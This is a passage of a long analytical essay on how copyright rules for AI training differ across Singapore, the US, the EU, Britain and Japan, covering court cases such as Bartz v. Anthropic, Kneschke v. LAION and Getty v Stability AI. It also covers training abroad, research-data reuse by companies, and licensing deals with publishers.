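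This definition fits model training better than the EU's does, since it expressly covers improving a program. But generating a picture is different from recognising one. *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (Singapore Academy of Law, 2026) devotes most of its discussion of the definition to the use of a work's expressive elements. It also examines each stage of model development, from data collection through pretraining to safety training, so lawyers evidently still consider the matter open.

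Users must have lawful access to the work, which a developer that gets around a paywall doesn't have. If the source is an infringing copy, the exception normally applies only if the user didn't know that. If the source is a flagrantly infringing site, the user must also have had no reasonable way of knowing. A company that knowingly trained on a pirate library would therefore find it very hard to rely on this exception.

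Singapore does not let right holders opt out, and a contract cannot take away the right to analyse a work. A contract can still regulate access, and someone who enters a database in breach of valid terms may not have lawful access. Terms that control access can be hard to distinguish from terms that ban analysis. For example, a subscription might let employees read every article but forbid automated downloading, which would make it useless for training. The Academy treats breach of contract and machine-readable instructions on websites as separate issues in its discussion of lawful access.

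The main restriction is that companies may use the copies only for analysis, and may supply them to others only to verify results or for collaborative research or study related to the analysis. A company can therefore train a product on works it has collected itself, but a nonprofit cannot give it a ready-made corpus for that purpose. A large company can afford to collect the works itself, while a start-up may find this harder, even though both have the same legal right.

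### Fair use in the United States

American law has no special exception for text and data mining, so developers rely on fair use. A developer usually copies first and defends the copying later if someone sues. The court then weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. The first factor includes whether the use is commercial, which can also affect the fourth because a product on sale is more likely to take customers from the original.

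Fair use protected both a nonprofit and a commercial company in two earlier cases about the same scanned books. Google scanned millions of books from university libraries and gave the libraries digital copies. The libraries pooled these in HathiTrust, a nonprofit digital library that lets people search the full text, while Google built its own search service. In 2014, the federal appeals court in New York held that HathiTrust's search was fair use, and in 2015 it held that Google's was too. Google's profit motive did not defeat its defence, because its service helped people find books without replacing the books.

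Companies can lose even when they copy for research. In 1994 the same court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their work. Texaco could have paid for licences through a clearing house, and the court counted the lost fees as harm to the publishers.

Two judges in the same California district court applied fair use to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup accepted the training as fair use but not the pirated library. He considered the training highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude's answers to users copied their work.

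The plaintiffs argued that Claude would help people produce a flood of competing books. Judge Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and decided that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. He also refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, because he thought the law did not entitle authors to that market. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated copies.

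Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he was much more sympathetic to the authors' position. Thirteen authors had sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, although it was commercial and Meta had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. He rejected the claim that Llama could reproduce the books, because tests had extracted no more than 50 words from any of them. Like Alsup, he did not count the lost licence fees as market harm.

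Chhabria thought the authors might have won on market dilution, the idea that a model trained on books can produce so many competing books that the originals sell less, but they had offered almost no evidence of it. He therefore decided in Meta's favour, while stressing that the ruling affected only these 13 authors and that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

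The two judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup regarded building the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification, whereas Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for. Neither ruling binds other courts. A developer that wants to be safe under both rulings would have to obtain its books lawfully and would still need to answer the market dilution argument.

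Chhabria's approach leaves a commercial laboratory more exposed to liability than a university. A company selling a model that can write thousands of romance novels a day might affect book sales, while a university that trains and studies a model without ever releasing it hardly will. The US Copyright Office has also endorsed the market dilution theory, and expects noncommercial research to be fair use if the resulting model cannot reproduce parts of the works it was trained on. But the university's advantage comes mostly from the lack of market harm, so it could shrink if the university released its model to everyone.

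### The ruling against Ross Intelligence

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a rival. Ross then hired another company to write about 25,000 legal questions with good and bad answers, and used them to train its system. The writers drew on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion.

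Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Ross won on two factors, because the headnotes were not very creative and its search engine did not show them to users. It lost on the other two, and competition with Westlaw was central to both. Bibas found that Ross had used the headnotes for a commercial purpose too close to Westlaw's and meant to create a market substitute. He also found that Ross had harmed a potential market for legal AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold any.

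On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports that all three judges found the headnotes protected by copyright. The group, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, thinks the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law might be an example.

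The Copyright Alliance, which represents right holders, thinks the decision matters well beyond legal search, as is clear from the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the decision may not carry over to generative AI. Bibas emphasised that the case did not involve it, and Ross was competing directly with the service whose material it had copied. Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, were not publishers, and their models did not do the same job as any one of the authors' books.

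A developer of a general-purpose model can therefore argue that Ross lost because it was building a replacement for Westlaw. Much of Bibas's reasoning supports that argument. His finding about a potential market for training data is harder to confine to direct competitors, since almost any right holder could hope to sell training data. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count that kind of loss.

A start-up entering a specialist market often needs the same material as the established company it hopes to challenge. If that company refuses a licence, and competing with it also weakens the fair use defence, the start-up may have no lawful source of similar quality. A large general-purpose developer is less exposed because it rarely depends on one competitor's material. Ross could not afford to keep fighting its case and closed in early 2021, years before the courts decided whether it had broken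 the law.

### What each organisation may do

The table compares these rules with the two research exceptions. The comparison assumes that each organisation obtained the works lawfully, and that training counts as mining in the EU and as computational analysis in Britain and Singapore. It covers only the copies made for training, not any that might remain inside a finished model.

| Rule | University laboratory | Nonprofit dataset builder | Spin-out | Commercial laboratory |
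|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 29A | May train for solely noncommercial research | May copy for its own noncommercial research, but may not pass copies on | Needs a licence to train a product | Needs a licence to train a product |
| EU Article 3 | May train for scientific research and ignore opt-outs | May copy if it qualifies as a research organisation; needs permission to publish the works | Excluded, except as a partner in a qualifying body's research | Excluded, except as a partner in a qualifying body's research |
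| EU Article 4 | May train for any purpose, without opted-out works | May copy works that are not opted out; needs permission to publish them | May train a product, without opted-out works | May train a product, without opted-out works |
| Japan's Article 30-4 | May train, unless it has an enjoyment purpose or causes unreasonable harm | May copy and supply works for analysis, within the same limits | May train a product, within the same limits | May train a product, within the same limits |
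| Singapore's exception | May train and share copies for verification or joint research | May copy for analysis, but may share copies only for verification or joint research | May train a product on copies it makes itself | May train a product on copies it makes itself |
| US fair use | Strong defence if the research is noncommercial and does not harm the market | Uncertain; depends on what it shares and how others use it | Possible defence, but weak if its product replaces the source | Possible defence, with greater risk if its model's output competes with the works |

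## How research data reaches commercial models

A company that cannot use a research exception may still benefit from one. A university or nonprofit lawfully copies works, turns them into a dataset or trained model, and publishes the result, which the company then uses in a product. Whether copyright law restricts the company depends on what the researchers share. Copies of the works are the hardest to share, a list of links is much easier, and using a trained model may require no further copying.

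### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Its training data came from LAION, a German nonprofit that Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher, helped found. According to *LAION Roars*, volunteers assembled the group's largest dataset, LAION-5B, for about $10,000.

LAION-5B is a table of 5.85 billion entries, each containing the web address of an image and a caption, but not the image itself. According to LG Hamburg (2024), the first judgment in a photographer's lawsuit against LAION, the group took addresses and captions from an existing American collection, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each caption matched its image. If it did, LAION added the address and caption to the table. LAION said its software then deleted the images, but the photographer disputed this.

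Researchers at LMU Munich and the start-up Runway trained the model on part of LAION-5B. Stability AI, a London company, donated the computing power, and 404 Media reports that it also funded the dataset's development. Stability AI then sold access to the model through its web service, DreamStudio. The developers also posted the weights online under a licence that allowed commercial use, so other companies could build products on the model without paying anyone.

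Making the model this way required at least two rounds of copying. LAION downloaded the images to check the captions, but it published only their web addresses, so whoever trained a model had to download the images again. LAION's right to make the first copies did not cover the second round. A company training in Germany would have had to leave out any works with a valid opt-out, and it could not assume LAION had already removed them, since a research organisation may ignore opt-outs. But once the weights were public, a company could use the finished model without downloading any of the training images.

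### The charge of "data laundering"

In a 2022 essay, the technology writer Andy Baio argued that companies were paying universities and nonprofits to collect data and train models, work that would have been legally riskier for the companies to do themselves. He called this "data laundering." A court might excuse the copying because noncommercial researchers had done it. The company could then sell the result and pass any questions about copyright or privacy back to the researchers.

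Baio also gives the example of WebVid, a collection of more than ten million captioned video clips from the stock agency Shutterstock. Researchers at Oxford compiled it, citing the UK exception for noncommercial research as their authority. Meta later used it to train its video generator, Make-A-Video.

LAION's defenders reply that open datasets mainly help people who could not collect the data themselves. LAION's founders wanted to ensure that large technology companies were not the only ones with so much training data. Google used LAION data for its Imagen model, but Google can crawl the web itself, which is much harder for a university department or a five-person company. LAION told the Hamburg court that other academic works had cited its paper on the dataset 1,403 times by April 2024. Publishing the data also let outsiders inspect it, which they cannot do with a company's private dataset.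 In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, and LAION took it offline.

Baio's term, "data laundering", fits the model better than the dataset. A list of links saves a company from finding and filtering images, but the company still needs a legal basis for downloading them. A company that uses published weights gets the benefit of training without making the training copies itself. It may still face lawsuits. Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion.

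The case for open datasets is convincing with respect to small developers, but the photographers whose pictures are used get nothing. The Hamburg appeal court treated this lack of payment as a consequence of the legislature's decision, according to heise online's *AI Training*. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht*, Ostendorff (2025) examines whether the research exception should cover open training datasets and ends with a proposal that includes compensation.

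### *Kneschke v. LAION*

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued LAION for downloading a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from a photo agency's website in the second half of 2021. He sought an injunction but lost in the Hamburg Regional Court in September 2024 and in the Higher Regional Court on 10 December 2025. Both courts found that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but the appeal court held that the German versions of both EU mining exceptions allowed the copying.

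Kneschke objected that companies were using the dataset to train commercial products. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, reports that the appeal judges considered building the dataset applied research because it was a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. They also noted that LAION made its results available to everyone, which inevitably included companies. The Regional Court had earlier said that companies do research too, even though the law gives them no special right to copy for it. It also took LAION's free release of the dataset as evidence of a noncommercial purpose.

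Kneschke could still have won by proving that a company had decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results. The Regional Court heard some evidence of company involvement, though the published judgment omits the companies' names. One company had provided computing power while LAION was getting started and employed two LAION members, including a co-founder who headed the company's machine learning operations. In a September 2021 chat, a LAION co-founder urged colleagues to hurry because someone at another company had contributed $5,000. The co-founder also allegedly offered that company an early look at the data.

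The court held that Kneschke had to prove control, and that employing two of LAION's members did not prove it. The chat did not change this, because nothing suggested that the company behind the $5,000 controlled LAION either. The appeal court also found no decisive influence, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025).

Under these rulings, a company can donate computing power to a nonprofit, employ some of its researchers and use what it publishes, as long as the company does not control the nonprofit. The safest course for the nonprofit is to give its data to everyone, including the largest companies. Selling the dataset cheaply to small European firms and withholding it from Google might do more for competition, but would make it harder for the nonprofit to show a noncommercial purpose.

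The research exception allows no opt-outs, so the appeal court could have decided the case on that exception alone. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* suggests that the judges also considered the general exception to make their decision less vulnerable on appeal. The photo agency's website had banned the use of "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" for any purpose, including downloading and scraping. The judges accepted that the agency could opt out on Kneschke's behalf and that the ban did not have to mention mining. But an opt-out for online works must be machine-readable, which they took to mean that a program must be able to interpret it as well as detect it.

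The Regional Court had leaned the other way, reasoning that LAION's software could already understand captions well enough to compare them with pictures, so LAION could probably have had software read the agency's ban as well. The appeal judges did not think that a program able to match captions could necessarily understand long terms of use. Kneschke had not shown that any program could do so in 2021, since the services he had cited in the lower court were from 2023. A nonprofit that lost this argument today would depend entirely on the research exception.

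Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling applies to training. Freshfields reads it as confirming that AI training counts as mining. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* likewise reports that the judges saw no reason to read the exceptions as excluding training. But Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, and Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) stress that the decision covers only the preparation of the dataset. The narrower reading looks right, because the judges found that comparing a picture with its caption was already mining, so the outcome did not depend on whether later training would be.

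The Munich Regional Court did rule on training, in the song lyrics case against OpenAI. It held that the general exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not those it makes during training, according to an editor's summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database. An appeal is pending. If both rulings stand, a German nonprofit may build a dataset that a German company cannot train on without licences.

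Kneschke took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held a hearing on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, describes an argument over whether LAION had done any mining. Kneschke's lawyer said that mining means analysing large amounts of data, but that LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. The lawyer's definition is hard to reconcile with the German statute, which defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works.

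Presiding judge Thomas Koch said the court would have to refer any open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the German judges were poised to do so. Their decision was due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would let the EU's highest court interpret the research exception, which is not at issue in *Like Company*, but dataset builders would have to wait for an answer.

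### Sponsorship, spin-outs and released weights

A company that sponsors university research cannot take a copy of the training corpus, but it can hire the researchers, because copyright restricts copying and does not stop them from using what they have learned. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion joined Stability AI, and in 2024 some of them founded Black Forest Labs, a German company that sells image models.

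A spin-out is equally free to use its founders' expertise but needs its own data. A British university that cannot hand over its copies can still publish a list of the videos' web addresses, as the Oxford researchers did with WebVid. A British spin-out could use such a list to find the videos, but would generally need a licence to copy them in Britain for commercial training. Meta could download the same videos in the United States and argue fair use. British law therefore restricts the university's own spin-out more than a large American company in using the list.

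Lists of links also work only for material that is openly online. If a university has mined 200,000 articles from subscription journals, a list of them is of little use to a start-up with no subscriptions, and a list of book titles does not help anyone who lacks the books. Links can stop working, so two developers using the same list a year apart may end up with different datasets.

Releasing the weights avoids these problems if the model contains no protected works. In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court found that a song-generating model from Suno, an American company, did contain them. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a compressed and slightly degraded version of the original. The court held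 that the songs the model had memorised were copies, and that Suno also infringed copyright by offering the model to the public. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno from copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

Suno is a company, and it collected the songs by getting around YouTube's download restrictions, so a university with lawful access would be in a better position on the copies made for training. It would be no better off if its model had memorised songs, and posting the weights online would go further than Suno did, because others would receive the model itself. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the London court found no memorised copies in Stable Diffusion, so the risk depends partly on the model and partly on the country.

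### Licences that forbid commercial use

Researchers can try to prevent commercial use of a dataset or model by releasing it under a noncommercial licence. Meta did this with its first LLaMA language model in February 2023, offering the weights to approved researchers for noncommercial work. Stanford researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA to make Alpaca, and had to forbid commercial use of it too, partly because of Meta's terms. One noncommercial licence can therefore restrict a series of later models, whoever makes them.

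These licences can be difficult to enforce. Someone posted the LLaMA weights publicly within about a week of their release, and people who downloaded that copy had never agreed to Meta's terms. A contract normally binds only those who accept it. Against anyone else, the developer needs a property right such as copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer produces with little human authorship. A licence on a list of links has a similar weakness, because nobody owns the fact that a picture is at a certain address. The people who compiled the list also cannot give or refuse permission to copy the pictures, since they do not own them.

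A noncommercial licence may also be a way to charge companies for commercial use. Black Forest Labs released one version of its FLUX.1 model for noncommercial use and sold commercial rights to it separately. A university could do the same with its own model. But selling licences might undermine the university's claim to the research exception in Britain, and perhaps in Germany too, where LAION's defence relied on giving its dataset away.

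### Who gains and who is stopped

Stability AI was well placed to gain from Stable Diffusion because it had computing power to contribute and a service to sell the result through. Thousands of smaller developers also gained, since they could adapt a model they could not have afforded to train. The largest companies had less to gain because they could already build their own datasets and models. The research exception can therefore bring new companies into the market when researchers publish a finished model, although most of them will adapt that model.

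Publishing only the dataset helps a narrower group, mainly developers that have the chips to train a model but no data team. LAION-5B cost about $10,000 to assemble, apart from the volunteers' time, so many companies could have afforded to make something similar. They would also have had to find people with the skills to do it and take on the legal risk of the first downloads. Training a model on the dataset would still have required far more computing power than LAION had used to compile it, so an open dataset does much less for a developer that has neither chips nor a data team.

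The effect on frontier models is probably even smaller, because frontier developers already crawl the web and LAION's method mainly supplies more of the same kind of material. Books, journals and other works that are not openly online could help a new competitor more, but those are the works a university is least able to share.

Restricting commercial use of research data would mostly hurt developers that depend on others for data or pretrained models. If courts decided that commercial reuse rules out the research exception, LAION and similar groups would have to stop copying or rely on the general exception, which would require them to find and honor every valid opt-out. Universities might withhold their model weights to avoid the same argument. A large company with its own crawler and lawyers would lose little and face fewer competitors building on free datasets and models.

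## Where companies train under different copyright rules

A company that can't lawfully copy books in Britain may be able to copy them in Virginia, train its model there and sell the result to British customers. If most developers can do this, a restrictive rule moves training elsewhere but has little effect on which companies can do it. If only large developers can, the rule also reduces the number of companies able to train models.

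A company can train a model abroad without moving there. Engineers in London can rent servers in an American data centre and control them over the internet. The crawler saves its copies to those servers and the training program runs on them, so American law governs that copying. After training, the company can keep the weights on the same servers and answer British customers' prompts from there, or post the weights online for anyone to download. But if an engineer downloads part of the dataset to a laptop in London, that makes a copy in Britain, and British law governs that copy.

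### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had taken millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train Stable Diffusion. According to the High Court's November 2025 judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Stability AI donated the computing power by giving two of the Munich researchers remote access to a cluster of Amazon servers. Those servers were outside the UK, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a TechnoLlama post by the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz. Getty dropped its claim about training shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that any of the training had happened in Britain.

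The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore never decided whether the training would have been unlawful in Britain. In a short December ruling on the final order, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she dismissed the claim but had the order record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on the claim.

Getty also relied on a British law that forbids a business to import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule clearly covers pirated DVDs made overseas. Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion, because producing the model's weights in Britain would have meant copying Getty's photographs unlawfully. As the media law firm Wiggin (2025) explains, Getty argued that an article can be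 an infringing copy without retaining a copy of the work. It didn't claim that the weights contained any photographs.

Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so software is not exempt just because it is distributed without a physical medium. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. The developers had used copies to adjust the weights without storing the copies in them. One expert at the trial compared the sizes of the dataset and the model. LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, roughly 64,000 times the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

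Pinsent Masons, another law firm, pointed out that under this ruling a developer can avoid British copyright by training elsewhere, provided the model doesn't store the works. Right holders can still sue in the country where the copying happened, and Getty has a separate case against Stability AI in the United States.

Guadamuz finds it ironic that Britain's strict rule leads developers to train abroad, which leaves British right holders with nobody to sue at home. He suggests that a broader exception would bring some training back within reach of British courts. That is true, but the exception would also make much of that training lawful, so most of the right holders' claims would fail.

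Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point on which she thought "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a model trained overseas on unlicensed works could be an infringing copy in Britain, as CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes.

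If Getty won, the effect would depend largely on how the developer supplies the model. Weights enter the country when a British user downloads them. A company that keeps its weights on American servers and sends back only answers could argue that it has imported nothing. The ruling might restrict open-weight models more than those of the largest commercial developers, which mostly do not release their weights. That would hurt British firms that build on open-weight models, even though they had no part in the training.

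### Britain's falling share of notable models

The UK government said in its economic impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), that it was not aware of any frontier training in UK data centres, but that it knew of firms and employees in Britain who help develop frontier models. It valued this development work at about £2 billion in 2024. These people can design a system in London while the training, which involves most of the copying, runs on servers abroad. One would expect this split if copyright mainly affects where companies train.

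According to the assessment, UK-based companies developed around 11% of "notable models" in 2010–14, around 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The UK government thinks copyright is probably a barrier to training the next generation of frontier models in Britain, but says other significant factors, including access to computing power and energy costs, may also explain the decline.

That caution is worth taking seriously because British copyright law did not become stricter for companies over this period. The main change was the research exception of 2014, which loosened the law for noncommercial work. An unchanged rule could still have become a bigger obstacle as models came to need far more data, but their need for chips and electricity also grew greatly over the same years. The three figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

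Britain's share of models falls whenever other countries build more, even if British companies build as many as before. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, so the British total can depend on which country is credited with its models.

The rest of the British AI industry has grown quickly under the same copyright law. It contributed £12 billion to the economy in 2024, more than double its 2023 contribution. About a third of British AI start-ups are reportedly considering moving abroad, but copyright doesn't seem to be the main reason. More than 25% of the firms cited better funding and a larger market, and a little over 10% cited the regulatory environment, which includes much more than copyright.

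In one passage of its assessment, the UK government described current law as effectively prohibiting the training of foundation models in Britain. In the report published alongside it, the government was unsure how far copyright reform would secure significant investment in AI development. These findings are in some tension, but both can be true because a company may need legal permission before it will train in Britain and still choose somewhere with cheaper power once it has permission.

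### Japan and Singapore as a check

Legal permission alone does not seem to be enough to attract frontier training. Companies have been able to mine works in Japan since 2009, and Singapore has a wide exception too, but neither country has become a centre for it. The UK government lists Japan, the United States and the EU as places where companies can train on publicly available works without negotiating licences, or can at least argue that the law allows it. It expects such laws to encourage AI development, but adds that other factors matter.

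Those other factors appear to matter a great deal. The leading frontier developers are American, not Japanese or Singaporean. In a ranking that the UK government cites, Britain has the world's third-largest AI sector, ahead of Japan and Singapore, even though its copyright rule is much stricter than theirs. China ranks second, although its copyright statute has no general exception for text and data mining.

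Japan's experience is strong evidence that a broad copyright exception isn't enough to produce frontier developers, but weaker evidence that exceptions don't matter. The United States has fair use, the largest technology companies and plenty of capital, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. Japan's exception may also have helped companies build smaller Japanese-language or specialist models, which wouldn't show up in a count of frontier developers. And a country with plenty of chips and investors might gain more from a change in copyright law than Japan did.

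### What researchers have measured across countries

The best cross-country evidence on copyright and data mining concerns academics. *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021) compares countries where academics need a right holder's specific consent to mine works with countries where they don't. It uses publication records to measure how much of each country's research involved data mining. Its methods are quasi-experimental, meaning they look for a causal effect in existing differences between countries rather than assigning rules at random.

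Data mining made up a significantly lower share of research output in the countries that required consent. Among those countries, Handke and colleagues found less mining research where the rule of law was stronger. They used the rule of law as a rough measure of how well a country enforces its rules. This pattern is what we would expect if copyright were holding researchers back, because it should do so most where people expect the law to be enforced.

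In an earlier paper, the same researchers (Handke, Guibault and Vallbe, 2015) used records from 42 large economies between 1992 and 2014, and adjusted for income per head, population and the rule of law. Their later paper also adjusted for broadband access. These adjustments make it less likely that the result just reflects rich countries having more data scientists, but they can't cover every difference between national university systems. For example, a country with an ambitious science policy might both fund more data mining research and pass a generous copyright law.

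The finding is also hard to apply to frontier models. A published paper that uses data mining may involve only a few thousand articles and an ordinary computer. The 2015 data predate both the generative AI industry and the EU's research exception, and the study did not count companies or the models they trained.

Even so, the study bears on whether copyright changes who does this work or only where they do it. Most academics can't move a project to another country whenever the law there is better, because their jobs, students and library subscriptions are at home. If they did less mining because they needed consent, some of that research probably never happened anywhere. A company with servers on two continents can move the work more easily. The study therefore supports the view that restrictive rules most affect people who can't move their work abroad.

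### The Lisbon Council's forecast

Biga's Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council gives much larger numbers. It compares the EU's opt-out system with an opt-in system, under which developers would need permission for every protected work, and with an unrestricted exception. In its central scenario, the unrestricted exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. The opt-out system would preserve €942 billion of that, or 79%, compared with an opt-in system that substantially slowed AI development. The remaining €258 billion is the estimated cost of letting right holders opt out.

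These projections can't be evidence that licensing slows AI down, because the opt-in scenario already assumes that it does. Europeans already use models trained elsewhere, so an opt-in rule that applied only to training in Europe could push all of that training abroad and still leave European businesses with much of the benefit of using AI. For the loss to approach €942 billion, the rule would have to hold back the use of AI as well as its development.

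Biga also warns that strict mining rules will drive companies to more permissive countries, because technology capital is highly mobile. But Japan and Singapore, two permissive countries in the study's comparison, have not attracted the leading developers. Biga's point about mobility is therefore a more persuasive reason to expect strict rules to drive training away than to expect permissive rules to attract it. Although Meta's funding doesn't make the estimates wrong, the company trains large models and would have to pay for many more licences under the opt-in system, which has the worst estimated results.

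### The EU's rules for models trained elsewhere

The EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to provide a summary of its training data and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Recital 106 states that the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no company can gain an advantage in Europe by following lower standards abroad.

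Unlike copyright law, the AI Act applies to developers that want European customers, even if they train their models on rented servers in Virginia. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the binding articles require a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't ordinarily govern copies made in Virginia. Only the recital plainly extends the duty to models trained outside the EU, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack. An American developer could therefore argue that it complies with EU copyright law by doing none of its copying in Europe. The argument is not frivolous, though a court might well reject it because it would defeat the recital's purpose.

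Enforcement is limited too. The Act doesn't give a photographer in Lyon a new copyright claim over copies made in America. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, but under recital 108 it should not check their training data work by work.

Britain has considered a similar condition for selling models there, and the UK government warns that developers might delay releases or withdraw if it cost them too much. It gives the example of Meta, which cancelled the EU release of a Llama model in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, though Meta was complaining about European regulation in general. The government also notes that leading developers have not withdrawn their models from the EU in response to the EU's transparency rules. Respecting opt-outs and publishing a summary costs much less than licensing every work, so Europe's experience is only a partial guide to the effects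 of stricter conditions.

If the EU can enforce its duties, developers will gain less by moving their training elsewhere. This could help or hurt competition. Large companies would lose some of the benefit of training in America, but a new developer would have to build a system for handling opt-outs before it could sell a model in Europe. But recital 109 of the Act limits the duties of firms that adapt existing models to the changes they make, so a start-up that fine-tunes an American model doesn't have to account for everything the original developer copied.

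### Whether small firms bear most of the cost

The UK government thinks small firms will find it harder to train abroad, and it accepts that it needs better evidence about fine-tuning and specialist models.

Stability AI complicates this argument. It was less than three years old when it released Stable Diffusion, yet it had the model trained on rented servers outside Britain. A firm can rent a server abroad with a credit card, perhaps in an afternoon, so cloud computing would largely solve a small firm's problem if the only obstacle were the location of its computers.

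The legal work is harder to arrange. A firm that trains in the United States needs advice on fair use, and may have to defend itself in more than one country. Hersey (2025), in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*, reported that Getty and Stability AI had each spent more than £7 million on the London case by December 2025. Stability AI was the overall winner at that point, but few start-ups could afford many cases like that, even if they won. The cost can also protect start-ups, because a freelance photographer is even less likely to be able to afford to sue them.

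Some training data can't easily leave the country where it is held. A firm building a model for British hospitals might fine-tune it on confidential records that its contracts require it to keep in the UK. To train on medical textbooks as well, it would have to license them for use in Britain or do that part of the training abroad. An American company training a general-purpose model on the public web doesn't face this choice.

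Other evidence suggests that copyright hinders fewer firms than these examples might imply. Many British AI companies outside the frontier already license data where they need to, or use their own. In a Microsoft-commissioned survey, 19% of British firms carried out some form of text and data mining, and 74% of those described external data as essential. But in official survey data, only about 1% of businesses reported that copyright risks were stopping or delaying their adoption of AI. This figure probably understates the problem for developers, because adopting AI is easier than training it. Developers are also far less numerous than users, so a rule can be a serious obstacle for them without showing up in a survey of all businesses.

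The argument is therefore strongest for firms that train specialist models or fine-tune existing ones on protected works in Britain. These firms are the most likely to have data, customers and staff that tie them to one country, and the least likely to have a legal department that can plan around its copyright law. The argument is much weaker for frontier training, because a small firm with enough money to train a frontier model could also afford to train it abroad, in Virginia for example.

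## What licences and settlements cost, and who gets them

Most commercial developers want a licence for some material, either because local copyright law requires one or the material is behind a paywall. A developer that can't get a licence can limit itself to older or openly licensed material, or copy without permission and risk a lawsuit.

### Who buys, who sells and at what price

In July 2023, OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's text archive. It later signed with publishers including Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, News Corp, Condé Nast and Hearst, according to the legal scholar Matthew Sag, who puts the value of such deals at hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta signed seven deals in December 2025 with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, has since signed with Meta too (Davies 2026, *Condé Nast strikes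 AI licensing deal with Meta*). Anthropic relied on fair use while its rivals paid, and made its first paid deal with a news publisher, also the Associated Press, only in November 2026 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

The table below lists some of these deals, with one legal settlement for comparison. The Indian prices come from *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). The information on the music deals comes from Christian Peukert, who studies the economics of data and copyright.

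| Buyer | Seller | Content | Reported | Price and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Condé Nast | Magazines | November 2026 | Several years; price not announced |
| Meta | News Corp | Newspapers | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| OpenAI | Bennett, Coleman and Co | *Times of India* and other titles | 2026 | Perhaps $5 million a year |
| OpenAI | Indian Express Group | Newspapers | 2026 | Perhaps $3 million a year |
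| Udio and Spotify | Universal and Sony | Music | 2025 | Price not announced |
| OpenAI | Reddit | User discussions | May 2024 | Price not announced |
| Anthropic (settlement) | Authors and publishers | 482,460 books | July 2026 | $1.5 billion in total, for past copying only |

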